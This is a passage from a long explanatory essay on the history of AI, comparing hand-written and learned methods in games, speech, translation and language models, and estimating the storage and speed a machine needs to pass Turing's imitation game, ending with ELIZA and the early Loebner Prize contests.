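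Muehlhauser read the paper himself and also found it largely correct. He defended Dreyfus against part of the charge of overreaching, arguing that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. That reading fits many passages, as well as Dreyfus's greater interest in neural networks in 1988. But it doesn't fit his call for non-digital machines, which he would hardly have needed if only the programming was at fault. The neural networks that later learned to handle ambiguous language ran on digital computers.

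## Which methods produced the strongest systems

The critics of the 1960s and 1970s had only weak programs to judge. By the 1990s, programs played several board games at or near world-championship level. Researchers could now use matches to compare hand-written programs with ones that had learned, and the early results were mixed.

### Draughts, backgammon and Othello

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta wrote almost all of Chinook, a draughts program, by hand. Like Samuel's program, it scored a position by adding up weighted features, but the team set the weights themselves and spent five years adjusting them. Chinook usually looked at least nineteen turns ahead. It could also look up the exact result of any of the about 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces. A computer had worked out these results backwards from finished games. In 1992 Chinook lost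 a match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, by two wins to four. After six draws in the 1994 rematch, Tinsley withdrew because of illness, and Chinook took the title.

In 2001 Schaeffer's group had Chinook learn its weights from practice games, and the program played about as well with them as with the hand-set ones. Learning could have saved the team years of work, but it didn't produce a stronger program.

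Backgammon favoured learning much more. The dice create so many possible continuations that a program can't look far ahead, so it has to judge the current position well. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network, TD-Gammon, to estimate the result from the current position. As in Samuel's program, training adjusted each estimate towards the next one. After about 1.5 million games against itself, the final version lost a 100-game match to the world champion, Malcolm Davis, by only eight points in 1998. Tesauro had also given it some hand-designed features and a short search.

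In August 1997 Michael Buro's Othello program, Logistello, beat the world champion 6–0. It searched deeply, as chess programs did, and Buro chose which patterns of squares it used. But a statistical procedure set more than 1.5 million weights for those patterns, using 11 million positions from practice games.

### Chess from Deep Blue to Stockfish

In May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) credits the win to several things, including a custom chip for searching chess positions, a system that ran many of these chips at once, and a complex scoring function. The machine examined up to about 200 million positions a second.

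Even at that speed, it had to skip most continuations. Chess programs of the time did this with alpha-beta search. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of at least 1, and then finds that the opponent can answer a second move with a reply that leaves the program with −2. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they could only lower that move's score further.

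Deep Blue's scoring function had about 8,000 features. People chose most of the features and weights, and data played a small part. Deep Blue's designers had worked on an earlier machine, Deep Thought. *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*, a recollection by one of its programmers, describes how they tuned that machine's weights in 1988 using least-squares fitting, which picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the program's scores and a set of target values. This was a modest form of machine learning, because people had already chosen the features.

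Twenty years later, the London company DeepMind removed nearly all of this human knowledge of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules and a neural network whose parameters were random. It learned as follows:

1. Given a position, the network puts out a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the result, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
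2. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves it has not yet tried much.
3. It chooses a move at random, giving more weight to moves that the search visited more often. The shares of visits are called π.
4. It plays both sides until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or 1.
5. Training adjusts the network to make (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖² smaller, where θ stands for all the parameters.

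If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the program goes on to win, the first term is 0.8², or 0.64, and training raises the value. The second term compares the probabilities the network gave the moves before the search with the share of the search's visits each move received. If the network gave two moves 50 per cent each, but one received 80 per cent of the visits and the other 20 per cent, the term is 0.69. Changing the network's probabilities to 70 and 30 per cent would lower it to 0.53. AlphaZero therefore learns from its own search, as Samuel's program did. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

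AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours of training on 5,000 specialised processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a leading chess program with a hand-written scoring function, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. People had still programmed the rules and the search, and designed the network's general structure and the way the board was described to it.

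The match was a flawed comparison. The programs ran on very different hardware, and each had exactly a minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. DeepMind answered most of the criticism in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to a championship's. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero's hand-written search mattered a great deal. DeepMind had measured the effect of search in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program on which AlphaZero was modelled. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, but the network alone, playing the move it rated most highly, reached only 3,055. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 per cent. In 2024 another DeepMind team trained a chess network that reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games without any search. However, it learned from Stockfish's assessments of positions from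 ten million games, and Stockfish had used search to produce them.

Stockfish provides the best test of learning, because its developers replaced its hand-written scoring function with a neural network and kept the search. The network had trained on millions of positions that the program had already evaluated by looking ahead. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in August 2020 the version with the network played 60,000 fast games against the version with the hand-written function, winning 24,193 and losing 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo points. The gap later grew to about 250 points, according to project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. A 250-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 81 per cent. The developers deleted the hand-written function in 2023, and version 16.1 was the first release without it.

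The Stockfish team also changed the training data. For version 14, they combined billions of Stockfish's own evaluations with billions from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. By version 18, in January 2026, they could train networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. They say version 19, also from 2026, still consistently wins engine championships.

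| Program | What people wrote | What came from data or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chinook, 1994 | Search, features and weights | Almost nothing |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Search, features and most weights | Some adjustment of weights |
| TD-Gammon, 1998 | Short search and some features | About 50,000 connection strengths |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Rules, search and network design | Choice of promising moves and scoring of positions |
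| Stockfish, since 2023 | Search and network design | Scoring of positions |

Learning was not necessary for superhuman chess, since Stockfish 8 did not use it and was far stronger than any person. Learning did produce better judgement of positions than decades of expert work had, but the strongest programs still combine it with search code written by people.

Go fits Turing's prediction better. *Learning to Play* (2026) says the game is too subtle for anyone to have found successful rules of thumb, so programs had to learn from records of games or by playing against themselves. This slightly understates what earlier programs achieved, since they had reached strong amateur level by playing out large numbers of random games from each position. But no program beat a leading professional on equal terms until 2016, when AlphaGo, which had learned from both human games and its own, defeated Lee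 Sedol.

### Speech, translation, images and language

Outside games, hand-written programs rarely got close to human ability. Researchers mostly replaced them, first with statistical methods that learned some numbers from data and then with large neural networks that also learned which features mattered.

In speech recognition, the first stage began in the 1970s, when some researchers wrote rules about the sounds of words and others used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another. The statistical method was dominant by the end of the 1980s. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft used a deep neural network to recognise the sounds. On a test of telephone conversations, this cut the share of words their system got wrong from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. The earlier system had also learned from data, so the improvement came from learning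 more of the task.

Hand-written translation programs stayed competitive for longer. In a US government evaluation in 1993, IBM's Candide, which had learned from the French and English records of Canada's parliament, produced more fluent English than the rule-based program Systran, but Systran preserved more of the meaning. Google used Systran's software for many languages until about 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system, which it began replacing with a neural network in 2016. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated Chinese-to-English translations at an average of 3.69 for the statistical system, 4.26 for the neural network and 4.64 for human translators.

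In image recognition the second stage happened quickly. Programs in the ImageNet contest had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, and the next best entry had 26.2 per cent. That entry also used machine learning, but it learned to classify images from features that people had designed, such as patterns of edges. AlexNet learned its own features from 1.2 million labelled photographs.

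The Winograd Schema Challenge is a useful test of language systems because Hector Levesque, an expert on representing knowledge in symbols, designed it to require common sense. A typical question asks what is too big in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer, so a program can't rely on grammar. The best entry in a 2016 competition got 58 per cent right, not far above chance. By 2019 a language model with no hand-written store of common sense like Cyc's had reached 90 per cent on a similar set of questions. The model may have used statistical clues in some of the questions, so the score doesn't prove that it had common sense in general.

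### How people train a large language model

Training starts with text prediction. Software divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network gives every possible next token a probability. If the next word after "She put the kettle on the" is "stove", and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. Training then uses backpropagation to adjust every connection slightly to reduce the error. If the probability rises to 0.25, the error falls to 1.39. This process repeats for trillions of tokens. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar and many facts, and often something about how arguments work.

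A network trained only this way continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give a higher score, r, to the answers they prefer. In the usual method, the reward model predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A's score is 2 higher, the probability is about 88 per cent. The language model then produces answers and is trained with their scores as rewards, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is reinforcement learning, a modern version of Turing's rewards and punishments.

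The extra training has large effects. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained on human feedback to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that lacked this training. Since 2024 developers have also relied heavily on rewarding models for results a computer can check, such as a correct mathematical answer or a program that passes its tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said this kind of reinforcement learning had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

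Companies now publish few details about their best models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its leading model, says only that the model combines years of work on text prediction, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend).

### Comparison with the child machine

| | Turing's child machine | A large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A little mechanism and many blank sheets | A network that people designed, with random connection strengths |
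| Main lessons | Orders and statements from a teacher | A huge amount of text that people mostly wrote for each other |
| Rewards and punishments | Come first, to teach it to obey orders | Come last, after it can already use language |
| Teaching | About as much work as teaching one child | No teacher for most of the text, then feedback from many people and from software |
| Finding a good design | The experimenter tries one child machine after another | Researchers compare many designs and training methods |
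| Inner workings | The teacher knows little about them | Developers can explain only a small part of them |
| After its education | It can go on learning and unlearning | Its parameters usually stay fixed until the developers train it again |

Turing's description matches the strongest systems well in three ways. He expected developers to start with a machine that knew little and teach it, to try different designs until they found a good one, and to remain largely ignorant of what was happening inside it. He was also right that a machine that learned would make mistakes without being specially coached to make them.

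The order of the lessons differs from the one Turing expected, and his own argument about information helps explain why. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, learning that word supplies log2 8, or 3, bits. Over 500 words of similar difficulty, the total is 1,500 bits. A verdict of "good" or "bad" on a 500-word answer supplies at most one bit. Turing expected his machine to need rewards before it could use a channel that carried more information. Text prediction doesn't need rewards first, because the next word in the text always provides the correction.

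Turing was most wrong about the amount of material. A child may hear about 100 million words by the early teens, whereas Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. Turing hoped that teaching would save people from writing everything out. In practice, developers collected text that people had already written for other purposes.

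The last row of the table shows another real difference. A language model can use what it reads during a conversation, but usually loses it afterwards unless other software saves it.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and a reply

Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a general conclusion from the history of chess, Go, speech and vision. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, had developed much of the theory of reinforcement learning. His argument runs as follows:

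1. The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades.
2. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This always helps at first and is satisfying to do.
3. Programs built this way eventually stop improving, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper.
5. So search and learning win in the long run, usually against the hopes of the researchers who worked on the alternative.

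He concluded that people should build only methods for discovering things into AI systems, because the world is too complicated for people to write down what there is to discover.

This differs from Turing's prediction because Sutton put search alongside learning. He counted Deep Blue as evidence for his view, even though he agreed that learning played no big role in it. By his account, a simpler approach based on search had beaten programs that relied on human understanding of chess. But Campbell and his colleagues named the complex scoring function as one reason for their success, so Deep Blue is weaker evidence than Sutton suggests. Stockfish's change of scoring function in 2020 supports him better. A trained network now does all of Stockfish's scoring, and the hand-written part that remains is mostly search. This makes it hard to accept the argument in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*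 (2025) that Stockfish's success undermines the lesson. Still, Stockfish's developers have filled that search with rules specific to chess.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human effort had shifted from writing rules for recognising objects to designing networks and assembling and labelling huge collections of data. Image-recognition networks such as AlexNet use convolution, a hand-built arrangement that applies the same feature detectors across the whole picture, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Brooks thought that making networks learn this for themselves would take an absurd amount of resources.

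He also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. A network can't rely on colour so easily, since the colour a camera records changes with the light. Brooks added that people learn from a handful of examples, that computer chips were improving more slowly, and that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He wanted researchers to count everything a method requires, including all the human ingenuity.

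Later work partly supports both Sutton and Brooks. In 2020 a Google team showed that networks without convolution could match or beat the best convolutional ones at recognising images, as Sutton would have expected. But they did so only after training on very large collections of up to 300 million pictures, and did worse with only about a million. Built-in structure had been reducing the amount of data needed, as Brooks said. His point about labels applies less to language models, because predicting the next word requires no labels. He was right that training the largest models would become too expensive for universities, but he was too pessimistic about progress, because companies were willing to pay for the training.

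The systems Brooks discussed still got most of their skill from data, and he did not show that hand-written knowledge of a subject could match what networks learn. His objections are strongest against the idea that learning alone is enough.

### Is learning enough?

Few researchers now think that people could write a leading general-purpose AI system by hand. Researchers disagree about whether present methods can reach human-level AI with more data, computing power and training. In a survey for a March 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

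The survey shows that many researchers were sceptical, but its respondents were not a random sample of the field. They may also have meant different things by "current approaches". Someone who expected success from language models with a better memory could have answered either way. Most of the progress in training models with checkable rewards came after the survey.

Sutton is among the sceptics, although people often cite "The Bitter Lesson" in defence of large language models. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that these models learn to imitate what people say but don't learn what will happen in the world if they act. In his view, predicting the next word isn't a real goal, and without a goal there is no way to tell a right action from a wrong one. He wanted machines that learn continually from the results of their own actions. He also thought that language models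 might turn out to be another example of the bitter lesson, because they depend heavily on human knowledge.

Training with checkable rewards partly addresses his objection, since a model that writes a program and is trained on whether it works is learning from a result. But the method works best where software can check the answer, and the model usually stops learning when training ends.

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, doubts that text is the right starting point. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still did not think large language models were a viable route to human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn mainly from video and other sensory data, and to build a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions. He estimates that a four-year-old has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, more than all the text used to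 train a typical large model. But much of that visual information is repetitive, and Turing's example of Helen Keller suggests that a mind does not need sight.

Both men want machines to learn in a different way, so neither argues for a return to hand-written knowledge. Gary Marcus comes closer to that position, since he thinks neural networks need to work with explicit symbols and rules.

People who expect present methods to keep improving rely largely on measured trends. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error fell steadily as they increased C, the amount of computation used in training. The error was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, so using ten times as much computation cut it by about 11 per cent. The relationship held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could predict how well a larger model would do before training it. Leopold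 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that more computing power and better algorithms were together equivalent to about a tenfold increase in computation every year. He expected further gains from giving models better tools, better memory and more time to work on each problem.

Sceptics can also use this formula, because halving the error would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. A small improvement in prediction can still make a large difference to what a model can do, but nobody can use the formula to predict which abilities will appear or when, or to show that AI will reach human level. It is mainly useful as evidence against the claim that progress must be about to stop.

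Recent results also favour the optimists. ARC-AGI-3 is a test designed to measure what AI still can't do, by the charity that runs it. It consists of simple computer games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives a score of 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same conditions in September 2026.

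### The software around the model

Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, and the 99.9 per cent run also cost less. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

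The harness mattered more than the model's reasoning setting. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent through the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness, as TNW noted. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

Both scores depend on training and hand-written software together, so the first 62.7 points can't be credited to training alone, or the other 37.2 to software alone. The Standard harness is itself hand-written, and a model has to have learned to write useful notes to do well with it. The adapter contains no solutions to the games. It mostly lets the model keep more of what it has already worked out, so much of the 37.2-point improvement may come from learned ability that the Standard harness prevents the model from using.

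The comparison therefore shows that designers can still improve a system a great deal by choosing how its model stores and retrieves information. It doesn't show whether better training would make this design work unnecessary. ARC Prize thinks that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

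In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find a route, another with rules for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It then checked the programs' predictions against what happened. These programs stated their rules explicitly, as McCarthy had wanted, but a trained network had written them.

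## How much storage a convincing machine needs

The networks behind today's strongest systems take up far more storage than Turing expected a machine to need for the imitation game. He predicted that computers would have 10^9 bits of storage by about 2000, and that this would be enough to play the game well. Computers reached that capacity years before 2000. It is still unknown whether 10^9 bits is enough, because nobody has built a machine of that size that plays well or shown that it is impossible.

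### How Turing reached 10^9

Turing did not show how he calculated the 10^9 bits for the game, but the figure is a tenth of 10^10, the lowest estimate he gave for the brain's storage. He thought that higher thinking used very little of that storage and that visual impressions filled most of it, so a tenth was probably more than he thought the game needed.

The result depends heavily on Turing's preference for the low end of his range. If the brain holds 10^15 bits, his highest estimate, then his figure for the player is only a millionth of the brain's capacity. In *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) put that capacity at no more than 10^14 bytes, or 8 × 10^14 bits, which is close to the top of Turing's range.

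Turing's own figure looks generous beside the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which he put at 2 × 10^9 bits, since no human player knows even half that much text by heart. The comparison also depends on how the machine encodes the text. Teleprinters of the time used five bits for each character, but Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries only about one bit per letter, because context makes most letters easy to guess. If Turing was counting five bits per character, a machine that encoded text at Shannon's rate could fit the whole encyclopaedia into less than half the storage he estimated.

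The psychologist Thomas Landauer later reached a similar figure from experiments. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he used measurements of how quickly people take in and forget information. People retained roughly two bits a second. At that rate, someone awake for sixteen hours a day would collect about 3 × 10^9 bits in seventy years, before any forgetting. Landauer's various estimates were around 10^9 bits.

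This is good evidence for Turing's guess about how much a player needs to know, but weaker evidence for his guess about storage, because Landauer counted only what memory tests can detect. He suspected that the brain can physically hold much more than it remembers, and that the spare capacity lets people recall facts so flexibly. A machine with just enough room for the facts might not be able to use them in conversation.

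Knowledge of the language itself may take up very little of the total. Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult English speaker has learned about 1.5 megabytes (some 12 million bits) of information about the language, mostly the meanings of words.

### The storage available by 2000

Gray, who worked at Microsoft, assessed Turing's forecast in his Turing Award lecture. He called the part about technology "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic", because a typical computer already had the necessary capacity. He misreported Turing's range for the brain as 10^12 to 10^15 bytes, but this doesn't affect his verdict on computers. He also said that personal computers were 10,000 times smaller than the brain, which by his own figure for the brain means about 10 gigabytes of storage, or eighty times what Turing asked for.

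In *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009), Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler found the forecast almost exactly right. They counted only main memory, the fast storage a computer works in, and noted that personal computers with 1 gigabit (128 megabytes) became common around 2000. Gray's larger figure makes sense only if it includes the hard disk.

The way Turing counted storage suggests that disks should be included. He listed the Manchester computer's storage as 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 bits each, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 bits each and about 300 bits elsewhere. The magnetic tracks, which did the job of a modern hard disk, made up 94 per cent of the total. If disks count, large computer installations had 10^9 bits by the early 1970s, almost thirty years earlier than Turing predicted. His prediction required capacity to grow about 6,000-fold from the Manchester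 machine, doubling every four years, and it grew much faster than that.

Gray concluded from the lack of intelligent machines that "we are missing something *very* fundamental". This agrees with Turing's view that the main problem was programming. However, Gray's conclusion assumes that the hardware of 1999 was adequate. If a convincing machine needs a thousand times more storage than Turing thought, hardware was still part of the problem.

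### What Llama-3.1-405B used

Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model from Meta, passed a three-party version of Turing's game in 2025. Meta published its parameters, so anyone can work out how much storage it takes up:

- In the usual format of 16 bits per parameter, it takes 405 × 10^9 × 16, or about 6.5 × 10^12, bits. This is 810 gigabytes, some 6,500 times Turing's figure.
- Rounding each parameter to one of sixteen values reduces this to 4 bits per parameter, or about 1.6 × 10^12 bits in all. This is still some 1,600 times Turing's figure, and the rounded model might play slightly worse.

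The model also needs working storage. To avoid repeating calculations, the software keeps about 258,000 numbers for every token of the conversation so far. At 16 bits each, that is about 4.1 million bits per token, so these numbers alone would fill Turing's entire store after about 240 tokens, or fewer than 200 words.

These figures show what one successful system used, and a smaller one might have passed too. Meta built the model to do many things that the imitation game doesn't require, such as writing software, solving mathematics problems and using several languages. Meta also wanted it to answer questions on a huge range of subjects, whereas a player in the game can sound more human by saying "I don't know".

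Developers have also learned to get more out of fewer parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and answered 44 per cent of a standard set of exam questions correctly. In 2024 Meta's Llama 3 8B scored over 65 per cent with less than a twentieth as many. Some of the questions may have leaked into the newer model's training data, but few researchers would attribute the whole improvement to that.

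### Tests of smaller models

No published three-party test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a model with ten billion parameters or fewer. Newer successes don't help to find the minimum storage needed either. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, report that ChatGPT 5.2 passed a three-party test in Finnish, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its leading models.

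Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written by a model. This was much easier for the model than Turing's game because participants only read finished discussions and couldn't question the writers. The 203 people who passed attention checks made 1,205 judgements. They identified the real discussion 56 per cent of the time when the other came from Llama 3 70B, and 66 per cent when it came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Llama 3 70B therefore misled them 44 per cent of the time, with about a sixth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-405B.

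*IMPersona* (2025) tested smaller models in live chat. According to Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues' *Who are you?* (2026), people who knew a particular person chatted with one partner and judged whether it was human. *IMPersona* reported that models as small as Llama-3.1-8B could imitate individuals worryingly well. Participants judged its fine-tuned models with access to stored memories to be human in 44 per cent of conversations. Imitating someone the judge knows is difficult, but the models didn't have to compete with a real person in the same round, so this figure isn't comparable with Turing's 30 per cent.

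| Model | Storage at 16 bits per parameter | Storage at 4 bits | Multiple of Turing's figure at 4 bits | Evidence that it can pass for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.5 × 10^12 bits | 1.6 × 10^12 bits | 1,620 | Passed a live three-party test |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.1 × 10^12 bits | 2.8 × 10^11 bits | 280 | Wrote convincing discussions for people to read |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^11 bits | 3.2 × 10^10 bits | 32 | Did well in one-to-one chats after further training |

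Size may also matter less than the kind of training. When models imitated the human side of conversations with chatbots in *DialogueForge* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B did worse than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Further training on real conversations improved the small models. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to spot partly because OpenAI had optimised it to be a reliable and safe assistant, which made its writing too polished for Reddit.

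Small models still don't write exactly as people do. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) used automated measures to compare people's replies on social media with replies from nine models, most of which had between four and eight billion parameters. A model could fail this test and still do well in Turing's, because software that compares thousands of replies can detect differences that a person might miss in five minutes.

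Google's Gemma 3 270M, released in 2025, matches Turing's figure almost exactly. Its 270 million parameters take up 1.08 × 10^9 bits at 4 bits each. It can follow simple instructions, but Google said it hadn't designed the model for complex conversation. It would probably do badly in the imitation game, though that wouldn't show that every program of its size would do badly too.

### How much a parameter can hold

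The space a parameter takes up is different from the amount of information it holds. In a 2024 paper in their series *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much information models store per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies, so they knew how much information each fact contained. For example, a birthplace chosen at random from 200 cities carries about 7.6 bits (log2 200). They then tested how many facts the models could reproduce. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it had appeared 100 times. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 made little difference.

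In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns and so can be reproduced only by memorising them. The models' capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The two results are compatible, because the biography experiment tested whether a model could use a fact to answer a question, which is harder than repeating a sequence.

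At these rates, a network would need about 280 million to 500 million parameters to hold Turing's figure of 10^9 bits. Llama-3.1-405B could hold about 8 × 10^11 to 1.5 × 10^12 bits, or 800 to 1,500 times as much. Both papers measured much smaller models, so applying their results to Llama-3.1-405B is an extrapolation. They also measured the most a network can hold, and a particular network may hold less.

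If Landauer's estimate is right, Llama-3.1-405B can store several hundred times as much as a person remembers. Most of that capacity is probably unnecessary for imitating one person for five minutes, which suggests that a much smaller model could pass. But the model also needs to interpret questions, keep track of what it has said and choose plausible replies. Neither paper measured how many parameters these skills take, so nobody can calculate the minimum size from the capacity for facts alone.

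### Whether machines needed to be faster

Turing thought that machines probably didn't need to be faster because they were already a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he considered a "margin of safety" against losses of speed elsewhere. Good's point about how much the brain does at once counts against this. Good put the number of neurons in the cortex at five billion, so a machine a thousand times faster than a neuron that dealt with them one at a time would still be five million times too slow. Turing may have thought that the game needed only a small part of the brain, but he didn't say how small.

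Language models need far more speed than he expected. For every token it reads or writes, Llama-3.1-405B performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 8.1 × 10^11 operations. A computer doing a thousand operations a second, faster than the Manchester computer, would take about 26 years per token. Gray estimated that the brain performs 10^14 operations a second and that a personal computer was a million times slower. Even if such a computer had enough storage for the model, it would take more than two hours per token.

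Even a network small enough to fit into Turing's 10^9 bits would be too slow. With 250 million parameters of 4 bits each, it would perform 5 × 10^8 operations per token. At a thousand operations a second, each token would take nearly six days. The personal computer of 1999 would need only five seconds per token, but in a five-minute game it could process just sixty tokens, including the interrogator's questions.

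Turing's remark is easier to defend if it applies only to the speed of each part. Forty million units that each performed 100,000 operations a second could together run Llama-3.1-405B at five tokens a second, but nobody could have built such a machine in 1950. A program that used only a small part of its store for each reply would also need less speed. Turing's programs worked this way, carrying out a few instructions at a time, but the networks that now play the game well use a large share of their parameters for every token.

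Training a model takes far more computation than playing the imitation game. Meta reported that it used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama-3.1-405B. By Gray's estimate, a brain performs about 6 × 10^22 operations in its first twenty years, roughly 600 times fewer. A game in which the model handles 2,000 tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^15 operations, roughly a twentieth of what the brain performs in five minutes. These comparisons are rough, because estimates of the brain's speed vary by several orders of magnitude. But they suggest that Turing underestimated the need for speed most when he considered how to educate his child machine. He estimated the work of teaching it but not the computation involved.

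## Fooling human judges: the prediction and the test results

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would win at least 30 per cent of five-minute rounds of the imitation game. Computers had the storage he asked for well before 2000, but nobody had a program that could use it to play that well. In 1952 he gave a figure of a hundred years, but for a different test.

### Fifty years or a hundred

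Turing's 1950 forecast was fairly modest, but he made a bolder one on the radio in May 1951. He said that by the end of the century a machine would probably answer typed questions so well that people would find it extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine was replying.

The hundred-year estimate comes from *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a discussion with Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman that the BBC recorded in January 1952. Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury of people who were not experts on machines. They would type questions to one hidden witness, and the machine would pass if it fooled a considerable proportion of them. Each jury would judge many times, and the witness would sometimes be a man so that jurors couldn't just answer "machine" every time. Newman supposed it would be a long time before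 a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". Turing agreed and said it would take at least 100 years.

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Diane Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. She is right that the 1950 forecast wasn't about passing, but the 1951 talk comes close to making that prediction. The phrase "no questions barred" can't explain the extra fifty years, because the interrogator could already ask almost anything in 1950. Turing may have imagined longer questioning, or questions from people as clever as Newman, but he didn't say so. He may also have become less confident.

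Turing's fifty-year forecast is better to check than his remark to Newman, because he gave it a time limit and a percentage. The remark was a quick answer about a harder test, and he never said how many jurors the machine had to convince.

### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, the first well-known conversational program. It had no knowledge of any subject. It looked for keywords in what a person typed, matched the sentence to a pattern, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy about my job", a rule for "I am" could produce "How long have you been unhappy about your job?" If it found no keyword, it might say "Please go on".

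In its best-known script, ELIZA played a psychotherapist. The role suited the program because a therapist who responds to a story about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats" seems to have a reason for asking.

Some people were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) notes that Weizenbaum called this a "striking form of Turing's test". Weizenbaum didn't measure how often it happened. He thought people's reactions to a talking machine depend partly on what they already assume about it.

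Regular contests began in 1991, when the American businessman Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person, and a smaller annual prize for the most humanlike entry. In the early years, each program could stick to a single topic. The first winner, PC Therapist, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", fooled five of the ten judges. Three judges also mistook a woman for a machine. She was an expert on Shakespeare, and one judge explained that no human would know so much about him.

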